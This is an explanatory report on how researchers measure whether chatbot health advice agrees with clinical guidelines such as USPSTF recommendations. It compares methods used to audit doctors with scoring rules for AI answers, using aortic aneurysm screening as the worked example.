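# Measuring whether AI health advice agrees with clinical guidelines

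## Clinical guidelines and what it means to agree with them

Clinical practice guidelines are documents in which professional or public bodies recommend how to handle a health problem, based on a review of the evidence. Chatbots now answer many of the questions that guidelines cover, and researchers have begun to compare their answers with the guidelines. For example, a 70-year-old man who used to smoke might ask a chatbot, "Should I receive screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm?" An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery where it passes through the belly, and it seldom causes symptoms before it bursts. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) gave this question as an example of those they put to 35 language models, the systems on which chatbots such as ChatGPT run, in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*. The US Preventive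 Services Task Force (USPSTF), a 16-member panel on preventive care, recommends one ultrasound scan for men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked (*Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm*, 2019). A chatbot that advises the man to have the scan agrees with that recommendation. Such agreement is called concordance in this report.

According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. No team of doctors could review so many answers one by one. A published guideline at least offers a standard set in advance, for reasons anyone can look up.

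### How a panel reaches a recommendation

The aneurysm recommendation is based on a systematic review, a search for all the relevant studies and an appraisal of their quality. The reviewers found four large trials with 134,271 participants, mostly men aged 65 or older, that compared people invited to a single scan with people who were not invited. The USPSTF reports that deaths from aneurysm were about 35% lower in the invited groups, or one death prevented for every 305 men screened. The panel weighed this benefit against the extra surgery in the invited groups, which had roughly 40% more operations. Some of those patients may have had an aneurysm that would never have caused them problems, though the panel found it difficult to estimate how many.

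The panel uses judgement to weigh such figures against each other, but it also follows rules. Under the USPSTF procedure manual, it gives more weight to an absolute reduction in risk (one death per 305 men) than to a relative one (35%), and more to outcomes that patients can feel or care about than to laboratory results. Expert opinion may inform the discussion but cannot replace evidence. The panel does not consider the cost of a service in this assessment.

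Two-thirds of the members must then vote for a draft. The panel posts the draft for public comment and then votes again. In the summer of 2019, some people who commented on the aneurysm draft wanted screening for more groups, but the panel declined because the evidence did not support it. Others raised the harms of screening, so the panel added a passage on overtreatment. The process generally takes one to two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*.

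So a guideline always lags somewhat behind the research, and it lags further when the panel does not meet. The USPSTF normally meets three times a year. It had not met for a year when the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named eight new members in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026).

### Strength and certainty

A panel has to decide how certain it is about an action's effects and how strongly to recommend that action. Readers of guidelines easily confuse these two judgements. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that more than 120 organisations endorse or use, separates them. Under the criteria in the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, a panel first rates its certainty for each important outcome, such as death or stroke, as high, moderate, low or very low. It considers,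 among other things, flaws in how researchers ran the studies, imprecise estimates, conflicting results, and evidence that bears only indirectly on the question. The panel then recommends for or against the action and labels the recommendation strong or conditional.

The certainty of the evidence limits how strong a recommendation can be, but does not determine its strength alone. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, and expect conditional ones in nearly every case where certainty is low. But a panel can be very certain of the effects and still give only a conditional recommendation, for instance when good trials show that benefit and harm nearly balance and sensible people would make different choices. The World Health Organization (WHO) names four main factors behind strength: the certainty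 of the evidence, the values people attach to the outcomes, the balance of benefit and harm, and the resources an action would use.

An Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) guideline on diagnosing tuberculosis shows what this means for a patient. If a recommendation is strong, nearly everyone in the patient's position would want the recommended action. If it is conditional, more than half would want it, but many would not.

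The USPSTF uses letters instead, and each letter combines the panel's certainty with the size of the net benefit (benefit minus harm). The table gives shortened definitions from the USPSTF manual. The last column shows how the 142 recommendations on the panel's website in May 2025 were distributed across the grades, according to Johnson and Gaissmaier.

| Grade | The panel's judgement | What clinicians should do | Number |
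|---|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty of a substantial net benefit | Offer the service | 14 |
| B | High certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one | Offer the service | 40 |
| C | At least moderate certainty of a small net benefit | Offer it to selected patients, using professional judgement and the patient's preferences | 8 |
| D | Moderate or high certainty of no net benefit, or of more harm than benefit | Discourage the service | 22 |
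| I | Evidence too scarce, poor or conflicting to weigh benefit against harm | Explain the uncertainty to any patient who is offered the service | 58 |

The I statement is the most common of the five and the easiest to misread. It means that nobody yet knows whether the service does more good than harm, not that the panel advises against it. For about four in ten of the entries in the table, an answer that agrees with the panel has to say that this is unknown, even to someone who wanted a yes or a no.

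### The parts of a recommendation

The recommendation in the aneurysm example has four parts that advice can get wrong: a population (men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked), an action (one ultrasound scan), conditions under which the action makes sense, and a strength (grade B).

The USPSTF gives four different grades on this topic, depending on the population. Men of the same age who have never smoked get a grade of C. Women who have never smoked and have no family history of aneurysm get a D. Women aged 65 to 75 who have smoked or have such a family history get an I statement, partly because only one of the four trials enrolled women and it was too small to be conclusive. A chatbot that gives all of these people the same answer will be wrong for most of them.

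A model may also misjudge which group a person belongs to. Researchers commonly count anyone who has smoked 100 or more cigarettes as having "ever smoked", so a man who gave up at 25 and thinks of himself as a non-smoker may still belong under grade B. The person typing is also not always the patient. OpenAI estimates that more than 40 million ChatGPT messages a week in the United States ask about healthcare for someone else, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Launches Free ChatGPT Workshops for Caregivers in Five U.S. Cities* (2026). Johnson and Gaissmaier avoided the difficulty by writing the relevant age, sex and history into every question. This was reasonable because the recommendations apply only to defined groups, but their test cannot show whether a model would have asked for these details.

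An answer can apply to the right person but recommend the wrong action. The USPSTF recommends a single ultrasound scan. Computed tomography also finds aneurysms accurately but exposes the patient to radiation, and a physical examination detects only 39% to 68% of them, so the USPSTF recommends neither for screening. Advice to repeat a normal scan every year would also depart from the recommendation, though less seriously.

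A short answer is most likely to leave out a recommendation's conditions. USPSTF recommendations cover only people without signs or symptoms of the disease. A 70-year-old former smoker with sudden, severe abdominal pain falls outside this recommendation, and an answer that repeated the panel's words faithfully but sent him for a routine scan weeks later could harm him. The panel also asks clinicians to consider not screening a man who could not undergo surgery or who has a short life expectancy, because finding an aneurysm would do little for him.

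Finally, the advice should match the strength of the guideline's recommendation, and the choice of verb can convey much of that strength. A man who has never smoked should hear that the scan is an option with a small expected benefit, and a man who has smoked should hear that the panel recommends it.

### Four ways of failing to agree

Advice that does not match a recommendation may contradict it, omit it, equivocate about it or overstate it. A chatbot contradicts the aneurysm recommendation if it tells the former smoker that he doesn't need a scan. It omits the recommendation if he asks which health checks a man of 70 should have and the reply covers blood pressure and bowel cancer but not the aorta. Omission happens mostly with open questions. When the user names the test, almost any reply will mention it, so a study that uses only questions naming the test will find few omissions.

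Equivocation means avoiding a definite recommendation, for example by listing considerations on both sides and telling the user to ask a doctor. Johnson and Gaissmaier used a language model to classify the answers in their study, and it labeled 98% of those from the 2025 round as equivocating or sending the user elsewhere for information. In the 2026 round, which included newer models, the share was about 85%. Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute most of the mismatch with the USPSTF to equivocation.

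Those percentages need careful interpretation, however, because an answer can hedge and still convey the recommendation. In one case, a simulated pregnant user asked about counselling to support breastfeeding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set out the likely benefits and then described the decision as personal. The rating model counted this answer as a match when the only question was whether it matched the recommendation, but classified it as equivocation when there were four types of answer to choose from. Researchers have adopted different rules for scoring such cases.

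Hedging can also be correct. Under a grade C recommendation, the decision depends on the patient's history and preferences, so an answer that leaves it open agrees with the panel. An I statement means that the panel found the evidence insufficient. Telling a 70-year-old woman who has smoked that the evidence is insufficient gives her definite information about the state of research, which "talk to your doctor" does not. Johnson and Gaissmaier accordingly categorized statements about missing evidence separately from equivocation.

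Overstatement is the opposite fault, in which the advice has the right direction but is firmer than the guideline. A chatbot overstates if it tells a man who has never smoked that he must have the scan, or if it presents a conditional recommendation as a rule. The user then loses a choice that the panel meant to leave open. A scorer who checks only the direction of the advice will pass such an answer, and may prefer it for its clarity.

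### From a clinician's text to a lay answer

Agreement is also harder to measure because guideline panels write mainly for clinicians, while chatbots advise patients. For grades A and B, the USPSTF instructs clinicians to offer or provide the service, which a patient cannot do. Grade C calls for professional judgement, which the patient does not have. The USPSTF prepares a consumer fact sheet with each recommendation, but the full statement, with its conditions and figures, is written for professionals.

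A scorer must therefore decide what a faithful lay version contains. USPSTF member Michael Barry gave a lay version when the aneurysm recommendation came out. *USPSTF Issues Final Recommendation Statement on Screening for AAA* (Endovascular Today, 2019) quotes him as saying that older men who smoke or used to smoke "should be screened", while those who never smoked "might also consider screening". His plain wording preserves the difference between grades B and C. In the same remarks, he listed fewer deaths, ruptures and emergency operations as benefits but did not mention the additional planned surgery.

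Whether a chatbot's answer can leave that out and still agree with the guideline depends on what counts as the recommendation. If only the summary line counts, the answer can omit the harms. If the panel's reasoning counts too, the answer should tell a man deciding about a scan that it may lead to an operation, and perhaps also that at least nine in ten aneurysms found by screening are below the usual size for surgery and call for repeat scans instead. A checklist that required every such point would favour long answers, which lay readers may not finish.

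Referral to a doctor raises a similar question. Telling the former smoker to "ask your doctor for an ultrasound scan" follows the recommendation, because he will probably need a doctor to arrange it. Telling him to "ask your doctor whether you need a scan" gives him little guidance. For the man who has never smoked, the same advice is close to what the panel recommends.

### What concordance does not measure

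A chatbot that repeats a mistaken guideline will score as well as one that repeats a sound one. Even the aneurysm recommendation is open to some debate. In the pooled trials, screening reduced deaths from aneurysm but had no measurable effect on deaths from all causes, and a reader who gave more weight to the second result might recommend the scan less firmly. Other guidelines rest on much weaker evidence or conflict with one another.

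Concordance also describes only the text of an answer, not what the reader takes from it. Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) describes research in which language models did well at identifying conditions and next steps, but people struggled to make sense of the answers, partly because they forgot or discounted some of the information. An answer can contain every point on a scorer's list and still leave the reader unsure whether to book an appointment.

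Whether his health improves depends on more than the advice. He has to get the scan, and few eligible Americans do. If it shows a small aneurysm, he has to return for repeat scans, and the USPSTF cites adherence to surveillance guidelines as low as 65%. Screening 305 men prevents one death from aneurysm, so any one man is unlikely to benefit. A study of this effect among chatbot users would have to follow many thousands of them for years, whereas a comparison with the guideline requires only the text of the answers.

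## How researchers measure whether doctors follow guidelines

Long before chatbots, health researchers assessed care mostly by checking what doctors did rather than how patients fared. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) explains why. Clinicians have more direct control over their own actions than over a patient's recovery. Comparing recoveries also requires adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start, whereas comparing actions only requires establishing which patients should have received them. Guidelines also consist largely of recommended actions.

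It is hard to find out what a doctor does in a private appointment. Researchers use three methods. In a chart audit, they read the patient's medical record afterwards. They can also send a standardized patient, a trained actor who presents the same case to each doctor and records what the doctor does. Or they can give the doctor a vignette, a written case, and ask how he or she would manage it. Each method produces a percentage of recommended actions, but the percentage differs between methods even for the same doctors.

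### Chart audits

A chart audit begins with a list of indicators. Each indicator is a recommendation reworded as something a reviewer can check in a medical record, such as whether a patient aged 65 or over had a flu vaccination. For the audit by McGlynn and colleagues, doctors at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed indicators based on national guidelines and the medical literature. Four panels of nine experts rated the proposals from 1 (not valid) to 9 (very valid), and only those with a median rating of 7 or more stayed on the list. The audit used 439 indicators covering 30 conditions and preventive care.

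Researchers drop much of a guideline when they turn its recommendations into audit indicators. For their audit of nursing homes, *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*, Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2024) extracted 5,609 recommendations from 139 guidelines. They discarded 2,136 early on because the recommendations had weak wording such as "may" or "could", concerned actions that staff were unlikely to document, named no definite action, or dealt with how a home was organised. Merging and redrafting left 630 draft indicators, and 236 remained after 41 experts reviewed them. An audit built this way tests few of the conditional recommendations, which leave a choice to the patient, so it shows little about how well staff handled those choices.

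The auditors then find the patients each indicator applies to. McGlynn and colleagues telephoned adults in 12 metropolitan areas, asked about their health and their doctors, and sought written consent to copy their records from the previous two years. They obtained at least one record for 6,712 people, or 37% of the eligible adults. These people were more likely to use health services than those who did not take part, which may have made care look more complete than it was.

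Twenty nurses with two weeks' training read the records and entered their findings in software that checked the entries for consistency. They needed about 50 minutes for each patient's records from one provider. To test the nurses' consistency, the researchers had the charts of 4% of participants read again and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters (1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). Kappa was 0.83 for whether the patient had a condition and 0.80 for the score on an indicator. It was lowest, at 0.76, for whether the indicator applied to the patient, that is, whether the patient was due the care.

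Finally, the auditors divide the number of times patients received recommended care by the number of times they were due it. A flu vaccination counted once per patient, no matter who gave it. A note on smoking counted once for each doctor who saw the patient, and follow-up after a hospital stay for asthma counted once per episode. In total, patients were due recommended care 98,649 times and received it 54.9% of the time.

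This figure depends heavily on the counting rules. Preventive care accounted for only 38 of the 439 indicators but more than half of the occasions (55,268), so routine questions about smoking and drinking count far more in the total than care after a hip fracture. Results also varied widely by condition and type of care. Patients with cataracts received 78.7% of recommended care, while those with alcohol dependence received 10.5%. Patients received 68.6% of recommended medication care but only 18.3% of recommended counselling, such as advising a smoker with lung disease to quit. Missing recommended care was a much larger problem (46.3%) than receiving care that was not recommended and potentially harmful (11.3%).

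*The Quality of Ambulatory Care Delivered to Children in the United States* (Mangione-Smith, DeCristofaro and colleagues, 2007) applied much the same method to the records of 1,536 children and found that they received 46.5% of indicated care. They received 67.6% of the care indicated for acute problems but only 40.7% of indicated preventive care. Doctors did best with colds and other upper respiratory infections (92.0%) and worst with preventive services for adolescents (34.5%).

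Later figures for American adults show little overall improvement. Levine, Linder and Landon (2016) used a national survey of more than 20,000 adults a year instead of charts, and found that delivery of recommended medical treatment rose from 36% in 2002 to 42% in 2013. Other measures stayed the same or got worse, according to Healio's *Efforts to improve outpatient care quality fall short* (2016). Recommended diabetes care stayed at 68%, for example, while avoidance of inappropriate antibiotics fell from 50% to 44%.

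Australian audits have found similar overall adherence rates. The CareTrack Kids study found 59.8% adherence in the care of children in 2012 and 2013, according to *Guideline adherence in the management of head injury in Australian children*. Hibbert and colleagues estimated 53.2% adherence in the care of nursing-home residents in 2021, though pandemic restrictions limited their study to 25 homes in South Australia.

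Results for single topics suggest caution about concluding that clinicians everywhere follow guidelines about half the time. For depression, McGlynn and colleagues found 57.7% adherence among American adults, while Hibbert and colleagues found 12.2% in the nursing homes they studied, with a confidence interval from 1.6% to 36.8%. Braithwaite (2018) reports 82.4% for mental health conditions in Australian children. Care may well differ that much between the three groups, but the indicators also differ. One indicator for the nursing homes required a comprehensive care plan, drawn up by several professions, for every resident with depression. Adherence percentages mean little without the indicators used to calculate them, and this will be just as true of percentages for AI answers.

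### Standardized patients

Chart audits capture only what doctors wrote down, whereas standardized patients observe the consultation itself. They also present every doctor with the same case, so differences in score cannot come from some doctors having sicker patients.

In *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, Luck and Peabody (2002) trained 45 professional actors, about six for each of eight cases. In five sessions, the actors learned to play the patient and remember what the doctor did. Right after the visit, each actor filled in a checklist of 35 to 45 items. For a man with a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, the items included whether the doctor asked how long he had been breathless, listened to his lungs and discussed giving up smoking. The checklist also included unnecessary actions, such as wanting to admit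 him to hospital. The doctors had agreed to see actors at some time during the year but did not know when.

Luck and Peabody tested the accuracy of the checklists by having the actors carry a hidden recorder. A trained reader then scored transcripts of the 40 usable recordings against the same checklist. The actors' checklists matched the reader's on 91% of 1,258 items, with a kappa of 0.81. The actors had ticked 95% of the items that the reader found in the transcripts and left blank 85% of those that the reader did not find.

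The actors therefore erred mostly in the doctor's favour, as they had been instructed to do when in doubt. This had little effect on the total score. Luck and Peabody's fitted line implies that a doctor who scored 60% from the recording would score about 62% from the actor. The recordings could not confirm another 287 items, all from the physical examination, because actions such as looking at a patient's fingers make no sound.

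In 27 of the 40 recorded visits, the doctors reported detecting the actor. Doctors who know they are being observed may work more carefully than usual, so even an accurate checklist may not describe a typical visit. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009), a review of ways to measure what clinicians do, cites a much lower detection rate, 3%, for earlier work at two clinics.

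Actors also cannot imitate conditions with obvious physical signs, and researchers avoid cases that might lead to an invasive test. An actor usually visits only once, so the visit may miss advice that a doctor would leave for the next appointment with a patient they know, such as diet advice for someone with diabetes. Training and scheduling actors is expensive, which explains much of the interest in written cases.

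### Vignettes, and all three methods on the same cases

A vignette costs little because the patient exists only on paper or on a screen. Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004) tested a computerised version in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*. The doctor goes through a visit in the usual order, from the history through the examination and tests to a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and a scorer compares the responses with criteria from guidelines. Doctors can complete vignettes at home, and a set of cases can show, for example, that a doctor manages depression well but heart failure badly.

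Doctors may not do in practice what they write in response to a vignette. To test this, Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, applied all three methods to the same cases. Actors presented eight cases to each of 20 doctors at two clinics for American veterans. The researchers scored the actors' checklists, the doctors' medical records of those visits, and the doctors' answers to vignettes describing the same patients. The 2004 study repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites, though not every doctor took part in every method.

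*An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* (Dresselhaus, Peabody and colleagues, 2004) compared the methods on 11 preventive care items, such as vaccinations, cancer screening and advice on personal habits. Hrisos and colleagues also summarise an earlier comparison by Dresselhaus and colleagues, with seven items, including questions about smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise.

| Comparison | Care measured | Standardized patients | Vignettes | Charts |
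|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peabody and colleagues, 2000 | Four common outpatient conditions | 76.2% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| Peabody and colleagues, 2004 | COPD, diabetes, vascular disease and depression | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| Dresselhaus and colleagues, 2000 | Preventive care, seven items | 61.7% | 48.3% | 45.8% |
| Dresselhaus and colleagues, 2004 | Preventive care, 11 items | 57% | 54% | 46% |

In every row, the figure from actors is the highest and the figure from charts is the lowest. Vignettes came closer than charts to what the actors reported, though only slightly in the first comparison of preventive care. The rows are not fully independent, because Peabody and Luck took part in all four comparisons and many of the doctors came from veterans' clinics.

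The actors' reports and the charts describe the same visits, so most of the ten-point difference between them must come from what the doctors failed to write down. The actors scored the doctors slightly generously, which explains perhaps two points. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) describes related work by Peabody's team in which records were inaccurate about the diagnosis 43% of the time. A second condition, such as high blood pressure in a patient who came about diabetes, was correctly recorded in only 27% of cases.

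McGlynn and colleagues found the same problem in their national audit, where only 15% of elderly participants had a flu vaccination noted in any chart but 85% said they had received one. They added such answers to the score where they had them, and they accept that another method might have raised their total by as much as ten percentage points, which would still leave about a third of recommended care undelivered. Charts can also overstate the quality of care. McGlynn and colleagues cite an overall false-positive rate of 6.4%, with the highest rates for entries about physical examinations and diagnostic steps.

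### Which indirect measures to trust

Hrisos and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2004 and collected 15 reports that compared an indirect measure (a chart, a patient's account or a clinician's own account) with direct observation by an actor, an observer or a recording. They found that the best measure depends on the clinical action being measured.

In one of the studies they reviewed, Wilson and McDonald taped consultations with 16 general practitioners in Nottinghamshire and compared the tapes with the medical records and patient questionnaires. The records included 83% of the blood pressure measurements on the tapes, but only 31% of the discussions about smoking and 29% of those about alcohol. Patients remembered 100% of the blood pressure measurements, 74% of the discussions about smoking and 75% of those about alcohol. The records almost never mentioned advice that was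 missing from the tape. Researchers can therefore usually trust a note that the doctor gave advice, but a missing note is weak evidence that the doctor gave none.

Across the 15 reports, charts were fairly accurate for physical examinations, laboratory tests and drug doses, but poor for counselling. Patients' accounts were the most accurate of the three, especially for counselling, though their memory faded with time. A chatbot only gives spoken or written advice, which is the part of a doctor's work that charts record least accurately. Comparing a chatbot's score with the 18.3% for counselling in McGlynn's audit would therefore be unfair to the doctors.

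The evidence on clinicians' own accounts, including vignettes, was inconclusive. Hrisos and colleagues object to the common practice of comparing average scores, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In a small Dutch study of urinary infections, general practitioners listed an average of 9.88 actions in a vignette and performed 10.04 with an actor playing a patient. The averages were close even though the doctors had reported too few of the obligatory actions and too many of the superfluous ones.

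The objection also applies to the table above. Peabody and colleagues partly answered it in 2000 by breaking their scores down by condition, clinic and level of training, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The ranking was less consistent when they broke the scores down by stage of the visit, which would reveal errors that cancel each other out in the overall scores.

A vignette's answer format also affects its results. A list of possible actions gives doctors hints that no patient provides, but doctors who write out their answers may leave out things they do without thinking.

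### What clinicians know and what they do

Results for written cases were much less favourable in a Chinese study. For *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* (2022), Zeng, Cai and colleagues sent actors on 720 visits to primary care clinics in seven provincial capitals. The actors portrayed patients with 11 conditions, ranging from colds to postpartum depression. At least a week later, the researchers asked the same clinicians to manage the same case as a virtual patient, an interactive vignette on a phone or computer. Of 268 clinicians, 80 agreed, and the researchers could match 146 virtual scores with an actor's visit.

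The researchers compared the paired scores using the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 only if every clinician scores the same on both methods. The coefficient was 0.37 for taking the history, 0.27 for the physical examination, 0.22 for treatment and −0.03 for laboratory tests and imaging. For diagnoses, a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.32. Clinicians' performance on screen was therefore a poor predictor of how they treated the actor.

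Some of the disagreement came from the software. For the physical examination, the program displayed every option, and clinicians carried out 34% of the necessary examinations on screen, compared with 11% in the clinic. For the history, they had to search for questions by keyword, and they did worse on screen than in the clinic (13% compared with 19%). Many found the search frustrating, and some gave up.

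Average treatment scores can match even when individual clinicians' scores do not. Clinicians chose 20% of the necessary treatments on screen and gave 21% in the clinic, yet the coefficient for these scores was only 0.24. This difference between group and individual results also explains part of the conflict with the American results. Peabody and colleagues proposed vignettes as a measure for groups of doctors, while Zeng and colleagues compared single consultations, which chance affects more. Chance cannot explain the whole conflict, because clinicians also ordered 57% of the necessary tests on screen and only 18% in the clinic.

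Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the "know-do gap", the difference between what clinicians know they should do and what they do with a patient. A doctor in a clinic may lack the time, equipment or incentive to do everything they know they should, while a doctor seeing a virtual patient has unlimited time and no other patients waiting.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, measured this gap in rural Sichuan. A fieldworker openly played a patient for 306 clinicians in village clinics and township health centres. The diabetes case began, "Doctor, I've been very thirsty recently." About a month later, actors presented the same cases unannounced. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

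| Condition and setting | Open test | Unannounced actor |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, township centres | 48.2% | 2.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes, village clinics | 28.2% | 6.8% |
| Angina, township centres | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| Angina, village clinics | 14.7% | 12.8% |

In the township centres, nearly half of the clinicians could recognise diabetes in a test, but hardly any did so with an unannounced patient. Meng and colleagues conclude that poor practice holds back care more than lack of knowledge does. Their figures support this for diabetes but not for the diagnosis of angina, which at least three in four clinicians also missed in the open test. In treating angina, however, the clinicians did fall short of what they knew.

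Doctors sometimes do more in practice than they write in response to a vignette. In all four American comparisons, they scored higher with actors than on vignettes. Researchers therefore have to establish how vignette scores relate to practice for each format and condition.

### From doctors to AI systems

Each of the three methods has a counterpart for language models, and some of the difficulties disappear. For example, a stored conversation contains every word of the advice, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what went unrecorded. But eligibility is harder to judge, because a medical chart usually gives the patient's age and diagnoses, while a chatbot user may not have mentioned either.

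Researchers can also put one question to a model a thousand times in separate conversations and count how often the answer changes. They should do this because a single answer would usually miss a mistake that the model makes once in fifty attempts. Repetition is harder with doctors, who remember a vignette they have already seen, which is why Zeng and colleagues waited a week between methods. A model also does not tire or hurry because of a full waiting room, so these explanations of the know-do gap do not apply to it. It may still do worse in use than in tests for other reasons, for instance because real users describe their problems less completely than test cases do.

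Audits of AI models can go out of date faster than audits of doctors. McGlynn and colleagues recruited patients between 1998 and 2000 and published in 2003. The delay mattered little because doctors' habits change slowly, as the figures from Levine and colleagues show. But a developer may replace a model within months, so an audit that takes three years would describe a product that few people still use.

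| Method with doctors | Counterpart for an AI system | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chart audit | Audit of stored conversations | The full advice is available, but the user's age, history and later actions may be missing |
| Standardized patient | Simulated patient: a scripted person or a language model that plays the patient | Researchers can run thousands of conversations without training actors or disguising a visit |
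| Vignette | Test case with a fixed wording | Researchers can repeat the same case a thousand times and measure how much the answers vary |
| All three | All three | The model does not tire, but its developer may replace it within months, so researchers have to repeat the measurement |

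## Scoring an AI answer against a recommendation

A test of AI advice works much like a vignette study, with a model in the doctor's place. The researcher selects recommendations, writes a question for each, fixes the model's version and settings, collects the answers and scores them. To show how far readers can trust the result, the researcher also checks the scorers against people who know the subject and reports how much the score could differ by chance. The example throughout is the 70-year-old man who used to smoke and asks about screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm.

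### From a recommendation to a set of answers

A researcher who picks a few topics by hand can make a model look better or worse than it is. Johnson and Gaissmaier avoided this by testing every recommendation on the panel's website. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guideline documents for *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*.

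A detail in the wording of a question can matter a great deal under one scoring rule and very little under another. Johnson and Gaissmaier had OpenAI's GPT-4o write questions that people in a given population might ask about a given topic. They then added a statement that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice". Few people would begin a real question that way, so in 2026 they also ran the questions without it. The share of answers that their rating model classified as equivocating fell from about 85% to 51%, while agreement with the panel hardly changed.

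The researcher also has to record the exact model version, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", because the model behind the product name "ChatGPT" changes. Even then, it may be impossible to repeat the test, because developers sometimes withdraw models, as they did with some of Johnson and Gaissmaier's first-round models before the second round.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering it to get a more stable score, even though this makes answers more uniform. If a model recommends the scan in 60% of its answers at the normal setting, it would recommend it almost every time at a temperature of zero, and the test would miss the other 40%. Developers of the reasoning models in the 2026 round no longer let users change the temperature.

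The number of answers to collect for each question depends on the purpose. Finding rare mistakes takes many answers. If a model makes a particular mistake in one of every fifty answers on average, ten answers have an 18% chance of including it, and about 150 are needed for a 95% chance.

### Four scoring rules

The following three answers to the man's question are invented.

- **Hedged:** "Men who have smoked are more likely to develop an aneurysm, and an ultrasound scan can find one before it bursts. Screening can also lead to repeat scans or to surgery that some men would never have needed. Whether it is right for you depends on your health and preferences, so talk it over with your doctor."
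- **Clear:** "Yes. Experts recommend one ultrasound scan for men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked."
- **Contrary:** "No, you don't need a scan if you feel well. But sudden, severe pain in your belly or back is an emergency, so call an ambulance if that happens."

The simplest rule is to score each answer as either matching the recommendation or not. This produces a percentage that anyone can understand, but somebody has to decide what counts as a match. The hedged answer leans towards the scan without recommending it. A scorer who requires a recommendation won't call it a match, but one who looks only at the direction will, as the rating model did with the breastfeeding answer in Johnson and Gaissmaier's study.

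Tan and colleagues instructed their LLM judge, the language model that scored the answers, to give a 1 to any answer that contained the recommendation's key idea or was merely consistent with it. Where a guideline advised against an action, an answer that did not suggest the action also scored 1. Under this rule, if a woman who has never smoked asked which health checks she needs, a reply that never mentioned the aorta would score 1 for agreeing with the panel's advice against screening her. Tan and colleagues' term for concordance, "adherence", includes this kind of agreement.

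A graded scale allows for partial agreement. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical answers in several languages, uses five levels. A 5 means no problematic deviation from the reference answer, a 3 means some deviation in an answer that is still broadly consistent and usable, and a 1 means a major contradiction. Raters should penalise an omission mainly when it affects correctness, safety or interpretation. The hedged answer might reasonably get a 3, though a stricter rater could give it a 2 because it leaves the man unsure whether anyone recommends the scan. The three-level rubric in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) assigns the middle score to hedged or suitably qualified statements.

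In classification by type, the scorer sorts both the answer and the recommendation into the same set of types, then checks whether their types match. Johnson and Gaissmaier used four types: recommending the action, recommending against it, equivocating or sending the user elsewhere, and stating that evidence is lacking. The hedged answer equivocates while the panel recommends the action, so the two disagree. This rule shows why an answer failed, but it is less suited to grade C recommendations, where leaving the decision open can be the right advice.

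The fourth rule splits the recommendation into a checklist and gives more weight to the important items. In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026), clinicians rated each guideline item as medium significance, worth one point, or high significance, worth two. The next table applies the same weights to an invented checklist for the aneurysm question.

| Point | Weight | Hedged | Clear | Contrary |
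|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the scan to a man of his age who has smoked | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Says that sudden, severe pain needs urgent care | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Names ultrasound as the test | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says that he needs only one scan if the result is normal | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Mentions possible repeat scans or surgery | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Points earned | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

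The clear answer earns one point for "one ultrasound scan", although a strict scorer might want it to say outright that a normal result needs no repeat. The four rules give these results:

| Rule | Hedged | Clear | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, by direction alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Match, recommendation required | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Five-point scale | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Type of answer (the panel recommends) | Equivocates | Recommends | Recommends against |
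| Weighted checklist | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The same hedged answer can get full, partial or no marks, depending on the scoring rule. A study that reports 80% concordance may therefore describe worse advice than one that reports 60%, if the first gives hedged answers full marks and the second gives them none.

The checklist produces two odd results. The clear answer gets little more than half marks because it is short. The contrary answer, which advises the man against a scan that the panel recommends, gets as many points as the hedged one.

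### Weighted coverage and contradictions

The checklist score is called weighted coverage:

*C* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of point *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the answer contains the point and 0 otherwise. Both sums include only the points that apply to the person asking. For the hedged answer, *C* = 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29. With equal weights it would be 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40.

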